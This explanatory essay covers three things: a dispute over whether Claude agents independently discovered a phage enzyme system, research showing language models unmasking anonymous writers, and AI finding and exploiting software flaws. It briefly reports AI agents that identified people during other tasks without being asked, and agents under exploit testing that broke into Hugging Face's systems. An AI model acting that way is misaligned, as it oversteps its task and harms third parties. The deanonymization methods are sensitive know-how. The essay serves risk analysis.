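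One agent came across a long series of repeats in the DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes the agent's notes, in which it called the DNA "spectacular" and described the repeats as visible "by eye". The agent then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

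Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs mainly in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and the array of repeating units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The array resembles part of CRISPR, a system that bacteria use to fight viruses and that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, RNA copied from an array guides an enzyme to the DNA it cuts, so changing the RNA changes where the enzyme cuts.

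Some of this was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described a reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill and a neighbouring region that does not code for a protein. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of the same system.

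In laboratory checks, Anthropic's own scientists found that when a phage carrying the array infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. This makes it unlikely that the repeats are a meaningless accident, but nobody knows what the RNAs do or whether the enzyme uses them. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might turn out to be a new way of editing genes, Hindustan Times reported. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results did not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. As of mid-October, other scientists had not reviewed the work for a journal.

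### A gap in cost

Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), makes a good case that ordinary methods would have missed the system. The report explains that a standard search program looks for relatives of known genes and sorts them by features the researchers chose in advance, so it ignores anything odd outside those features. Large surveys usually end with an expert reading through the results to catch such oddities, but experts cannot keep up with databases that double in size every four years.

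The agent's advantage here was in time and effort. It described the repeats as visible by eye, and biologists first noticed CRISPR in much the same way, as a strange repeating sequence in bacterial DNA. Programs that detect repeats have existed since the 1990s, so anyone who had thought to run one on the DNA beside these enzymes could have found the array. Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis. At ten minutes each, one person could look at all 3,500 candidates in about 15 working weeks.

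The agents did contribute more than speed, since nobody had told them to look for repeats. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London regards that as a real change from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin is less impressed by the claim that the agents worked independently. He notes that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Those biologists gave the agents a valuable hint, even if it was the only one, by choosing a family of enzymes whose genes often have interesting neighbours.

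The result supports Gwern's prediction, because a model found something when somebody paid for it to look. It has little bearing on Zahavy's argument, because proposing that an enzyme, a protein and an array belong together is a modest explanatory step, and nobody has yet taken the harder step of explaining what they do. ART also does not show a gap in understanding between people and AI, since Claude has not offered an explanation of the system that people fail to follow.

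### The claim from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed that the finding was new. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's result matched their work. He told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", not just studies of related proteins.

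The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of New York Times reporting, gives more details. Mestre says he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He says the group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI located on its own. He had used Claude constantly for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes.

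Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he could not prove it. He thinks information about his research might have reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists might have brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He considers the second explanation more likely.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so his account is consistent with the claim about earlier publications. The team's lack of access would rebut a charge of copying, but Mestre has not made one. The denial about training matters most, and only Anthropic holds the records needed to check it. Even if it is true, people may have guided the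 search more than the announcement implied, which is the explanation Mestre prefers.

Some evidence favours Anthropic. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude Mythos 5 recognising the repeats as it read the raw DNA, and that they traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the model detected the pattern, but weaker evidence that nothing else led the model to this enzyme, because a model that had absorbed hints about where to look would still have to read the DNA to find the repeats.

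Independent discovery is also common. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system, which suggests that several groups were getting close. Scripps News reported that mathematicians made complaints similar to Mestre's after OpenAI announced a solution to a well-known problem. Until Mestre publishes his drafts, outsiders cannot compare his finding with Anthropic's, so it is too early to say who was first.

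The dispute matters less for whether people could have found the pattern themselves. If Mestre had the same finding, people had already made it through their own work, perhaps with some help from Claude. If he did not, the repeats were still easy to see once someone looked in the right place. Either way, there is no evidence that experts had searched this DNA for such a pattern and missed it.

### What would settle the matter

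The other cases don't provide such evidence either. The Imperial College group already had the answer that the co-scientist proposed, and mathematicians had already published the solutions that GPT-5 found. BioMysteryBench remains better evidence of a gap between AI and people in detection, though its questions had known answers. A convincing case would need an answer that nobody had, even though a group of experts had seriously looked for it.

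Testing the model on sealed data would be the most direct way to rule out contamination. A laboratory could sequence a new collection of phages and keep the results offline until the model's training was finished, so that the model could not have been trained on the answer. The model and a group of experts would then receive the same files, software and question. If the model reported a new system that the experts had missed, a separate laboratory could test whether it was real.

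Sealed data would not exclude background knowledge, such as earlier papers about related viruses, nor should it, because experts have that knowledge too. To learn how much a model owes to one source, developers could train two versions on data that differ only in whether they include that source, but this would be very expensive for a large model. A cheaper check would be to ask the existing model what lies beside the reverse transcriptase in MarsHill, without giving it the DNA or access to the internet. If it described the array, it must have learned about the array in training. If it could not, the result would be less conclusive, since a model can be influenced by something it cannot recite.

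Developers could extend the idea behind the relativity test to many smaller discoveries by training a model only on material up to a certain year, giving it the data that scientists had at the time and checking which later findings it anticipated. A hundred modest discoveries from the following decade would give a success rate, which a single famous case like general relativity cannot. Mixing in plausible claims that later proved false would show whether the model could distinguish them from the real discoveries. People eventually made every discovery on such a list, so the test could measure how much earlier a model might have made them, but it could not show that a model can find things people never would.

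Researchers who share unpublished work with a model could protect themselves by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. The string reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can compute the string again and confirm that the text has not changed. If Mestre had posted hashes of his drafts as he wrote them, he could now prove what he knew and when. That would establish his priority, but not whether his work had influenced Claude.

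Preregistration, or publishing a study's plan before carrying it out, would deal with selective reporting. Any wide search turns up some false patterns, and a company could announce only the most exciting result. Anthropic's laboratory evidence makes chance a poor explanation for ART itself, but the risk of announcing a chance pattern grows with every unreported search. The plan would state the prompt, database, budget and criteria for success, and the researchers would report on all 20 candidates and any earlier searches that found nothing.

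Anthropic's search would be a good one to repeat in this way because it would be affordable to have people do the same search. Three experienced biologists could divide the 3,500 candidates among themselves and finish in about five weeks, without knowing which ones the agents had chosen. If one of them picked out ART, that would confirm that the agents' advantage was in cost. The biologists could then re-examine the candidates that only the agents had flagged, taking as much time as they wanted. If they still could not see what was there, that would be evidence that the agents can detect things people cannot.

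## Identifying people from scattered traces

Deanonymization means linking an unnamed or pseudonymous record to a real person. Of the ways to misuse AI's ability to find connections, it has the strongest evidence and needs very few further steps to cause harm. Someone who works out which employee wrote an anonymous complaint only has to tell the employer, whereas someone who infers that a compound might be poisonous still has to make it and get it to a victim.

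### Thirty-three bits

Singling out one of 8 billion people takes about 33 bits of information, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Each bit halves the number of candidates. A fact true of a share p of people supplies log₂(1/p) bits, so a fact true of one person in eight supplies three. Bits from independent facts add up.

Suppose that an anonymous poster lets slip six things about herself over several years. The shares here are rough guesses:

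| Fact | Share of people | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Portugal | 1 in 800 | 9.6 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Is in her early forties | 1 in 16 | 4.0 |
| Works as a vet | 1 in 2,000 | 11.0 |
| Is left-handed | 1 in 10 | 3.3 |
| Has twins | 1 in 40 | 5.3 |

On these figures, even the rarest fact fits four million people, but the six together provide about 34 bits of information. About one person in 20 billion would fit all six by chance, so the expected number of other people who match is about 0.4, and the chance that nobody else matches is roughly two in three (e⁻⁰·³⁹ ≈ 0.68). If she also mentions her birthday without the year, which adds 8.5 bits, the expected number of others falls to about 0.001.

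Real facts overlap, so together they supply fewer bits. If 80 percent of vets are women, learning that this vet is a woman supplies only 0.3 bits instead of one. Facts can also be false, and a searcher who trusts a false one will rule out the right person. Even with 34 bits, the searcher still needs another record that links some of the same facts to a name, such as a veterinary clinic's staff page.

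### Results from before language models

In the 1990s, Massachusetts released hospital records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked for the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters shared his birth date, three of those were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. The hospital records also listed birth date, sex and ZIP code, so she could tell which records were his.

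Sweeney later estimated that ZIP code, birth date and sex single out 87 percent of Americans. The share is so high because possible combinations far outnumber people. About 30,000 ZIP codes, 27,000 plausible birth dates and two sexes make 1.6 billion combinations, for a population then of about 250 million. If people were spread randomly across the combinations, 86 percent would have one to themselves. The close match is partly luck, because people cluster in some ZIP codes and age groups. Philippe Golle repeated the analysis in 2006 and got 63 percent.

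In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, replacing their names with numbers. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov found that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, was enough to pick out that subscriber's record in 99 percent of cases, even if two of the eight ratings were wrong. Their program gave more weight to films that few people had rated, since a match on an obscure film rules out more people than a match on a popular one. It accepted the best match only if it was far better than the runner-up. When they compared the data with a few dozen public profiles on the film site IMDb, they found two matches that they considered nearly certain.

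Location data provides identifying information even faster. *Unique in the Crowd*, by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013), examined 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving an hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Picking one person out of 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits of information, so each point supplied about five bits.

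All of these attacks started from tables, where a program can find the birth date or the film title in a fixed column. Forum posts aren't organized this way. A complaint about the ferry to work reveals roughly where the writer lives, but someone has to read it and think about which towns have a ferry. The effort this took protected most pseudonymous writers, because few people would do that much work to identify a stranger.

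Language models can do this kind of reading, and they seem to improve on the old methods. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the Netflix data. When the attacker had the least information, the agents recovered 79.2 percent of identities, compared with 56.0 percent for a classical matching method. The agents also sometimes linked records to people during other tasks without being asked to.

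### Matching posts to names

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran the most thorough test so far of identifying people from ordinary writing. So that they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts, removing names, usernames, personal websites and similar identifiers but keeping details that fit many people, such as universities and hobbies. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

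The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times, so about 90 percent of the names it gave were right. In almost every other case it declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. A human investigator who took three hours and charged $50 an hour would cost $150 per attempt.

People who wrote about less distinctive things were harder to find. The agent identified nine of 36 Reddit users who had posted on a forum about software careers, and named the wrong person for one other. Most of these users had written about general software topics without mentioning employers or projects that would set them apart.

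When a model searches the web, it is hard to tell how much the model contributes and how much the search engine does. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system that matches profiles between two fixed databases. One model condenses a person's posts into a short profile, a search program finds the most similar profiles in the other database, and further models compare these candidates and estimate how likely the best one is to be correct. The researchers could then measure recall at 99 percent precision. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to the same data.

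| Task | Candidates | Recall of Netflix method | Recall of language-model system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn page to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier posts to later ones, after a year's gap | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% |
| Match a Reddit user's film reviews in two sets of forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

The older method scored near zero partly because it was used for something it wasn't designed to do. For the LinkedIn task, it had to reduce every person to a list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages and cities, and could not use anything else they had written. But the models' ability to weigh evidence clearly mattered, since recall on that task fell from 45.1 to 4.4 percent without the models that compared the candidates.

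The film task illustrates how bits of information accumulate. The system used only film reviews, and about half the users had discussed just one film in both sets of forums. At 90 percent precision, the system found 3.1 percent of those users, but 48.1 percent of users who had discussed ten or more of the same films.

Lermen and colleagues do not think their system finds anything a person would miss. They write that it uses "the same signals that a skilled investigator would recognize", and that the cost is what has changed. They did not test investigators on the same profiles, so this is their judgement. It is convincing, though, because the profiles consist of details anyone can understand, such as a city, a profession and an unusual hobby. A determined stalker could always spend a few weekends reading one victim's old posts, but the lower cost makes such a search practical for someone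 with ten thousand targets or only a passing grudge.

### Redacted interviews

The Hacker News users had never tried to hide. Interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 were a better test of protection, because some identifying details had been removed. The set contained 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to particular published works. Some of those works had several authors, so the link did not always identify the interviewee.

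Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from the same set who had talked about their past research. Their agent proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine correct and found that the other two contradicted the transcripts. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the right answers, so both results depend on the researchers' own checking.

Nine out of 33 overstates the risk for everyone else in the dataset. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Some correct guesses may have gone unverified, but the difference is still large. Unlike office workers, scientists have usually published papers under their own names about the projects they describe, which makes them easier to identify.

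So that they could check the systems' answers, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews from the public web pages of real people. The best systems named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of them. These people had all introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where guests invite questions from the public, so they were unusually easy to look up. Masking the names of places and organisations did not help much, because the remaining description of the person's life and work still contained identifying information. In a sample of interviews that at least one system had solved before masking, at least one system still solved 85.3 percent afterwards.

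### How far the results carry over

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures are probably too high for real targets. Someone who posts a link to their LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity and probably reveals more about themselves than a whistleblower would. Removing the direct identifiers afterwards still leaves those other details in the profile. The Reddit tests avoid this problem, but they match earlier and later posts from the same account, and a person who keeps a separate account to discuss an illness may write quite differently there.

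Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn task, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 to 55 percent as the number of Hacker News accounts rose from 1,000 to 89,000. The researchers project about 45 percent for a million accounts, but had no pool that large to test.

A more serious difficulty is that many targets have no match in the attacker's database. This lowers precision, for the same reason that a test for a rare trait produces mostly false positives. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system would still find 9 percent of those who did, at 90 percent precision.

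That estimate is fragile because it rests on tests with only 5,000 profiles that had no match. If the system had wrongly named someone for just one of them, the expected result would be about two false names for every 10,000 targets, and only one of those targets could yield a correct name. Precision could then be no higher than a third. The estimate therefore relies on a confidence setting at which the system made no mistakes on those 5,000 profiles. That record is still compatible with a true error rate of about one in 1,700, and at that rate nearly all the names would be wrong. The result is encouraging for an attacker, but it does not measure what would happen across a whole platform.

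### One unsigned text

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no database, web search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing, so they could use only the text and what they had retained from training.

The most striking results come from 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. The reviewers wrote anonymously, and the conference never published their reviews. Hal Daumé III, one of the study's authors, had access to them because he had co-chaired the conference's programme. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released that month, named the right reviewer for 55.4 percent of the reviews, or 50.1 percent if the name had to match exactly. Random guesses from the list of 3,342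 reviewers, which the model did not have, would be right about 0.03 percent of the time.

Other models did less well. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.8 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 37.7 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose parameters anyone can download, 5.4 percent. The models could not have memorised the answers, because the reviews and their authors' names had never been public.

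The researchers also collected texts that people had published after Fable 5.2's training data ended. The model gave the correct username for 31 percent of 1,258 Reddit comments. The rate varied widely between forums. It was 79 percent on a forum for the programming language C++, but only 13 percent on one where people ask anthropologists questions.

Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25 percent or more for about a quarter of the recent texts, and 87 percent of those answers were correct. An attacker could therefore ignore the less confident guesses and be right most of the time. About one in eight of the remaining names would still be wrong, and the person named might suffer the consequences instead of the real writer.

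### Is it a gap in detection?

Desai and colleagues did not report a comparison with human guessers, so whether this is a gap in detection has to be judged indirectly.

Accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen. The researchers separately asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar it was with each reviewer's name, on a scale from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed 76 percent of the reviews by people it rated 3, and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it identified 69 percent of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but 2 percent of those by users with no recent activity there. If the model could identify unfamiliar writers from prose alone, its accuracy on them should not have been so close to zero.

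Familiarity can also mean knowing which researchers work on which problems. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each of 34 recent papers on language and computing, and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12 percent of the time. Given the title and abstract, it did so 53 percent of the time. When it had the full text and was asked to name the author, it succeeded 76 percent of the time. Knowledge of the field could therefore explain much of its success at identifying papers' authors, although the full text clearly helped.

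The models' stated reasons support the same conclusion. For a signed review in a scientific journal, Fable 5.2 cited the writer's description of their own speciality, their position in a long dispute about whether economic growth makes people happier, and their British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. An economist in that field might well have guessed the writer from the same clues. Models' explanations don't always accurately describe how they reached an answer, but these clues were in the text.

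People are not especially good at this, though. Claire Le Goues and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computer science conferences whether they could guess who wrote the papers they were reviewing. Between 74 and 90 percent of the reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on the topic were more likely to guess but no more likely to be right. This is not a fair comparison, because the authors had tried to hide their identities and many reviewers did not guess at all.

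On the evidence so far, the models' advantage seems to come more from wide reading than from sharper perception. Regulars on a small forum often recognise each other's comments, and an editor may recognise a reviewer she has worked with for years. Fable 5.2 can do something similar for thousands of people in many fields. If so, people could do the same work at greater expense, but the difference in expense would be unusually large because nobody available to hire has read as widely as the model.

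Researchers could test this by giving experts the list of 3,342 reviewers, everything those people had published and several weeks to study it, then asking them to identify who wrote a sample of the reviews. If the experts could not identify reviewers whom Fable 5.2 had identified without a list, the model would be detecting something that people cannot.

The answer makes little difference to someone who is identified, but the role of familiarity affects who is at risk. People with little public writing are fairly safe from this method for now, while prolific writers are at risk whenever they write something unsigned. The group at risk is also growing. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit commenters as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8 to 38 percent on accounts it was slightly familiar with.

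Deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them. Having an AI system rewrite a text to disguise its author helps, but not reliably. It cut Opus 5.5's accuracy in attributing Reddit comments from 16.8 to 10.4 percent, and on a smaller set of unpublished reviews, two models' accuracy fell from about 41 to 15 percent. Stories by well-known authors remained easy to attribute, because a rewrite that keeps the plot and themes also keeps much of what identifies the author.

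### Private traits from faces

Someone might also want to infer a
 private trait, such as sexual orientation. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from an American dating site. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, their program picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time. For women, it was right 71 percent of the time. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women. Human judges who saw single photographs were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women.

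The apparent gap in detection may reflect a difference in training, since the program had learned from thousands of labelled examples and the judges were online workers with no special training. Nobody knows how well people would do after similar practice.

Critics also disputed what the program had learned. Wang and Kosinski suggested that face shape partly indicated sexual orientation, perhaps because of hormones before birth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018) that grooming and camera angle were a more likely explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that answers to a few yes-or-no questions about things like makeup and glasses could distinguish lesbian from straight women about as well as the program did from one photograph.

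A replication supported parts of both positions. John Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, trained new models on 20,910 photographs from dating sites. The better one was right for 68 percent of men and 77 percent of women, which supported the basic finding. Its predictions did not change when people altered their makeup, glasses or facial hair, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' explanation. But a model given only heavily blurred faces was still right for 63 percent of men and 72 percent of women, so broad patterns of colour and brightness accounted for much of the accuracy. Leuner concluded that the study could not separate the effects of face shape from those of grooming and lifestyle.

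In a later study, Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang (2024) took more care with the photographs and tried to predict political views instead. To hold self-presentation constant, they photographed 591 people in a laboratory with neutral expressions and no makeup or jewellery. After they adjusted for age, sex and ethnicity, the program did almost no better than human raters. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with the participants' answers, and the raters' guesses had a correlation of 0.21. Both were better than chance, but they accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's views.

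Whether the signal comes from bone structure or from a haircut matters for misuse, because the people in most danger are those who hide their orientation, and a man who hides it will probably not present himself as he would on a dating site. False alarms are also common, because most men are straight. In Wang and Kosinski's calculation for 1,000 men, of whom 70 were gay, only 47 of the 100 men whom the program rated most likely to be gay actually were.

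### Documented use

There is little public evidence that anyone has used these newer methods to hurt people. The clearest case of a state reading a trait from faces comes from China. In 2019, the New York Times reported that police in the city of Sanmenxia had used facial recognition some 500,000 times in a month to check whether passers-by were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The harm did not depend on discovering anything new, since a police officer could often make the same guess by looking, but the software let police make far more checks than officers could have made themselves.

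In 2021, The Pillar, a Catholic news site, obtained commercially available location records from the dating app Grindr. It linked one phone to a senior official of the US bishops' conference through the places the phone had visited, and he resigned. De Montjoye and colleagues had warned about this method eight years earlier, and it did not require a language model.

Most recorded cases of people using language models to identify someone are only attempts. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to find out who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another had asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI said the model returned only public information.

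There is no known well-documented case of a state, a stalker or a company using a language model to unmask an anonymous writer, or of anyone using a program like Wang and Kosinski's against gay people. Lermen and colleagues mention surveillance of dissidents, targeted advertising and personalised scams only as possibilities.

Companies that run language models are well placed to try this because they hold their users' conversations. In a demonstration in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), an attack linked two conversations by the same person, five months apart, among more than 40,000 others. Several tools that rewrite prompts to protect the user's identity made almost no difference. The demonstration tested what providers could do, and the paper contains no evidence that any provider has done it.

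The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Each step of such a search can look like ordinary summarising or research, so the requests are hard to block and hard to notice afterwards. Victims usually learn that someone has found them, but not how. A nurse who loses her job over an anonymous blog cannot tell whether a colleague recognised her stories or her employer pasted them into a chatbot.

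## How a finding becomes harm in software, chemistry and biology

Most dangerous findings, unlike the name of an anonymous writer, are only the first step toward causing harm. An AI system that helps only with that step leaves the later steps as hard as before.

A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law gives a sense of how much this matters. If finding the connection takes a share s of the total effort, and AI makes that stage k times faster, the whole job takes this fraction of the original effort:

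(1 − s) + s/k

If finding the connection is 80 percent of the work of an attack, making that step a hundred times faster cuts the total work to about 21 percent of what it was. About 95 percent remains if finding it is only 5 percent of the work. This calculation only measures saved effort, because it assumes that the attacker could have found the connection without AI. If no person could have found it, AI allows an attack that would not otherwise have happened, however much work remains.

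### Old flaws in well-tested programs

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws that the software's own developers did not know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three cases, all of which the developers had fixed by then:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it.
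- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

A flaw's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judge that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack. Age is also an uncertain guide to how hard a flaw was to find. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw, along with several dozen other findings, took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, which might pay an experienced auditor for a few weeks.

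Contamination is less of a worry here than with the enzyme system or the Erdős problems, because the model could not have read in training about a flaw that nobody had reported. Carlini and colleagues searched for unknown flaws partly for that reason. The model had presumably read about many similar mistakes, but so have human auditors.

Most of these flaws seem to be ones that people could find with more time and effort. Anthropic claims that AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, which implies that the most skilled people can still do it. Programmers can also understand a flaw once it is explained. The FFmpeg case is some evidence that AI can detect flaws that people cannot, since researchers have tested that program unusually hard, but nobody knows how many experts had read that line with an attack in mind.

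OpenAI and outside researchers found a severe flaw that had existed since 2014 in PHP, a programming language used for websites. It is unclear how much of the discovery was a model's work. Joseph Perry, a security specialist, later said in IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* that obstacles of time and complexity are "soluble just by turning them into a compute bill".

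### From a flaw to a break-in

A software flaw is harmless until someone writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Writing exploits used to require scarce skills, but models have become much better at it. In one test, Carlini and colleagues gave models a set of known flaws in one component of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning.

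Software flaws are also easier to turn into harm because an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the program, needs no materials, and can use the same exploit against every machine that runs the flawed version. But finding a flaw does not always lead to a working exploit. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that keeps a cloud service's customers separate from each other, but could not build a working exploit for it.

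Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the first model at this level. Experts had tested it against a browser and an operating system, both built to resist attack, and it had found unknown flaws in each and combined them into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen older flaws in training, so it also built a test from 20 flaws made public in the previous few months. During that test, Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported.

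OpenAI made this assessment itself, and a controlled test is easier than an attack on an organisation that is watching for intruders. But a real break-in had already happened by accident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on exploits got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The incident is better evidence than any benchmark that the last steps from a finding to harm in software no longer need a person.

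### Finding faster than fixing

Defenders can run the same search first, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about software depends on this. Carlini and colleagues expect it to work in the long run. They compare language models with fuzzers. Security researchers once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but developers now run them routinely to catch flaws before release. Carlini and colleagues warn, however, that attackers could benefit more at first if AI companies release such models carelessly.

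Both companies therefore limited access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models. OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

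Companies that own their code have used this head start to fix flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Other businesses used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious, and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

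Anthropic (2026) gave updated totals for flaws of every severity on its public dashboard on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. The share of real flaws fixed is somewhat higher, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review and some of those will be mistaken. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to fix those flaws.

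Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the results are poor. In the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. The ledger and the dashboard disagree, but the share fixed is small in both. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic released too little detail for anyone to check its claims. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, limiting access to one model gives defenders less of a head start.

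Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94 percent of the reviewed findings are real. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as minor, so they confirmed only 24 percent as security flaws. This does not directly contradict the 94 percent, because Anthropic counts a real bug as a success even if the maintainer does not consider it a security problem. The rate is probably also low because people have searched curl's code so thoroughly that few serious flaws may be left.

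Slow repair matters because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 25 exploitable flaws and an attacker's search has an independent 10 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁵). If the maintainers fix three, that chance falls only to 90 percent. They would have to fix 23 to lower it to 19 percent.

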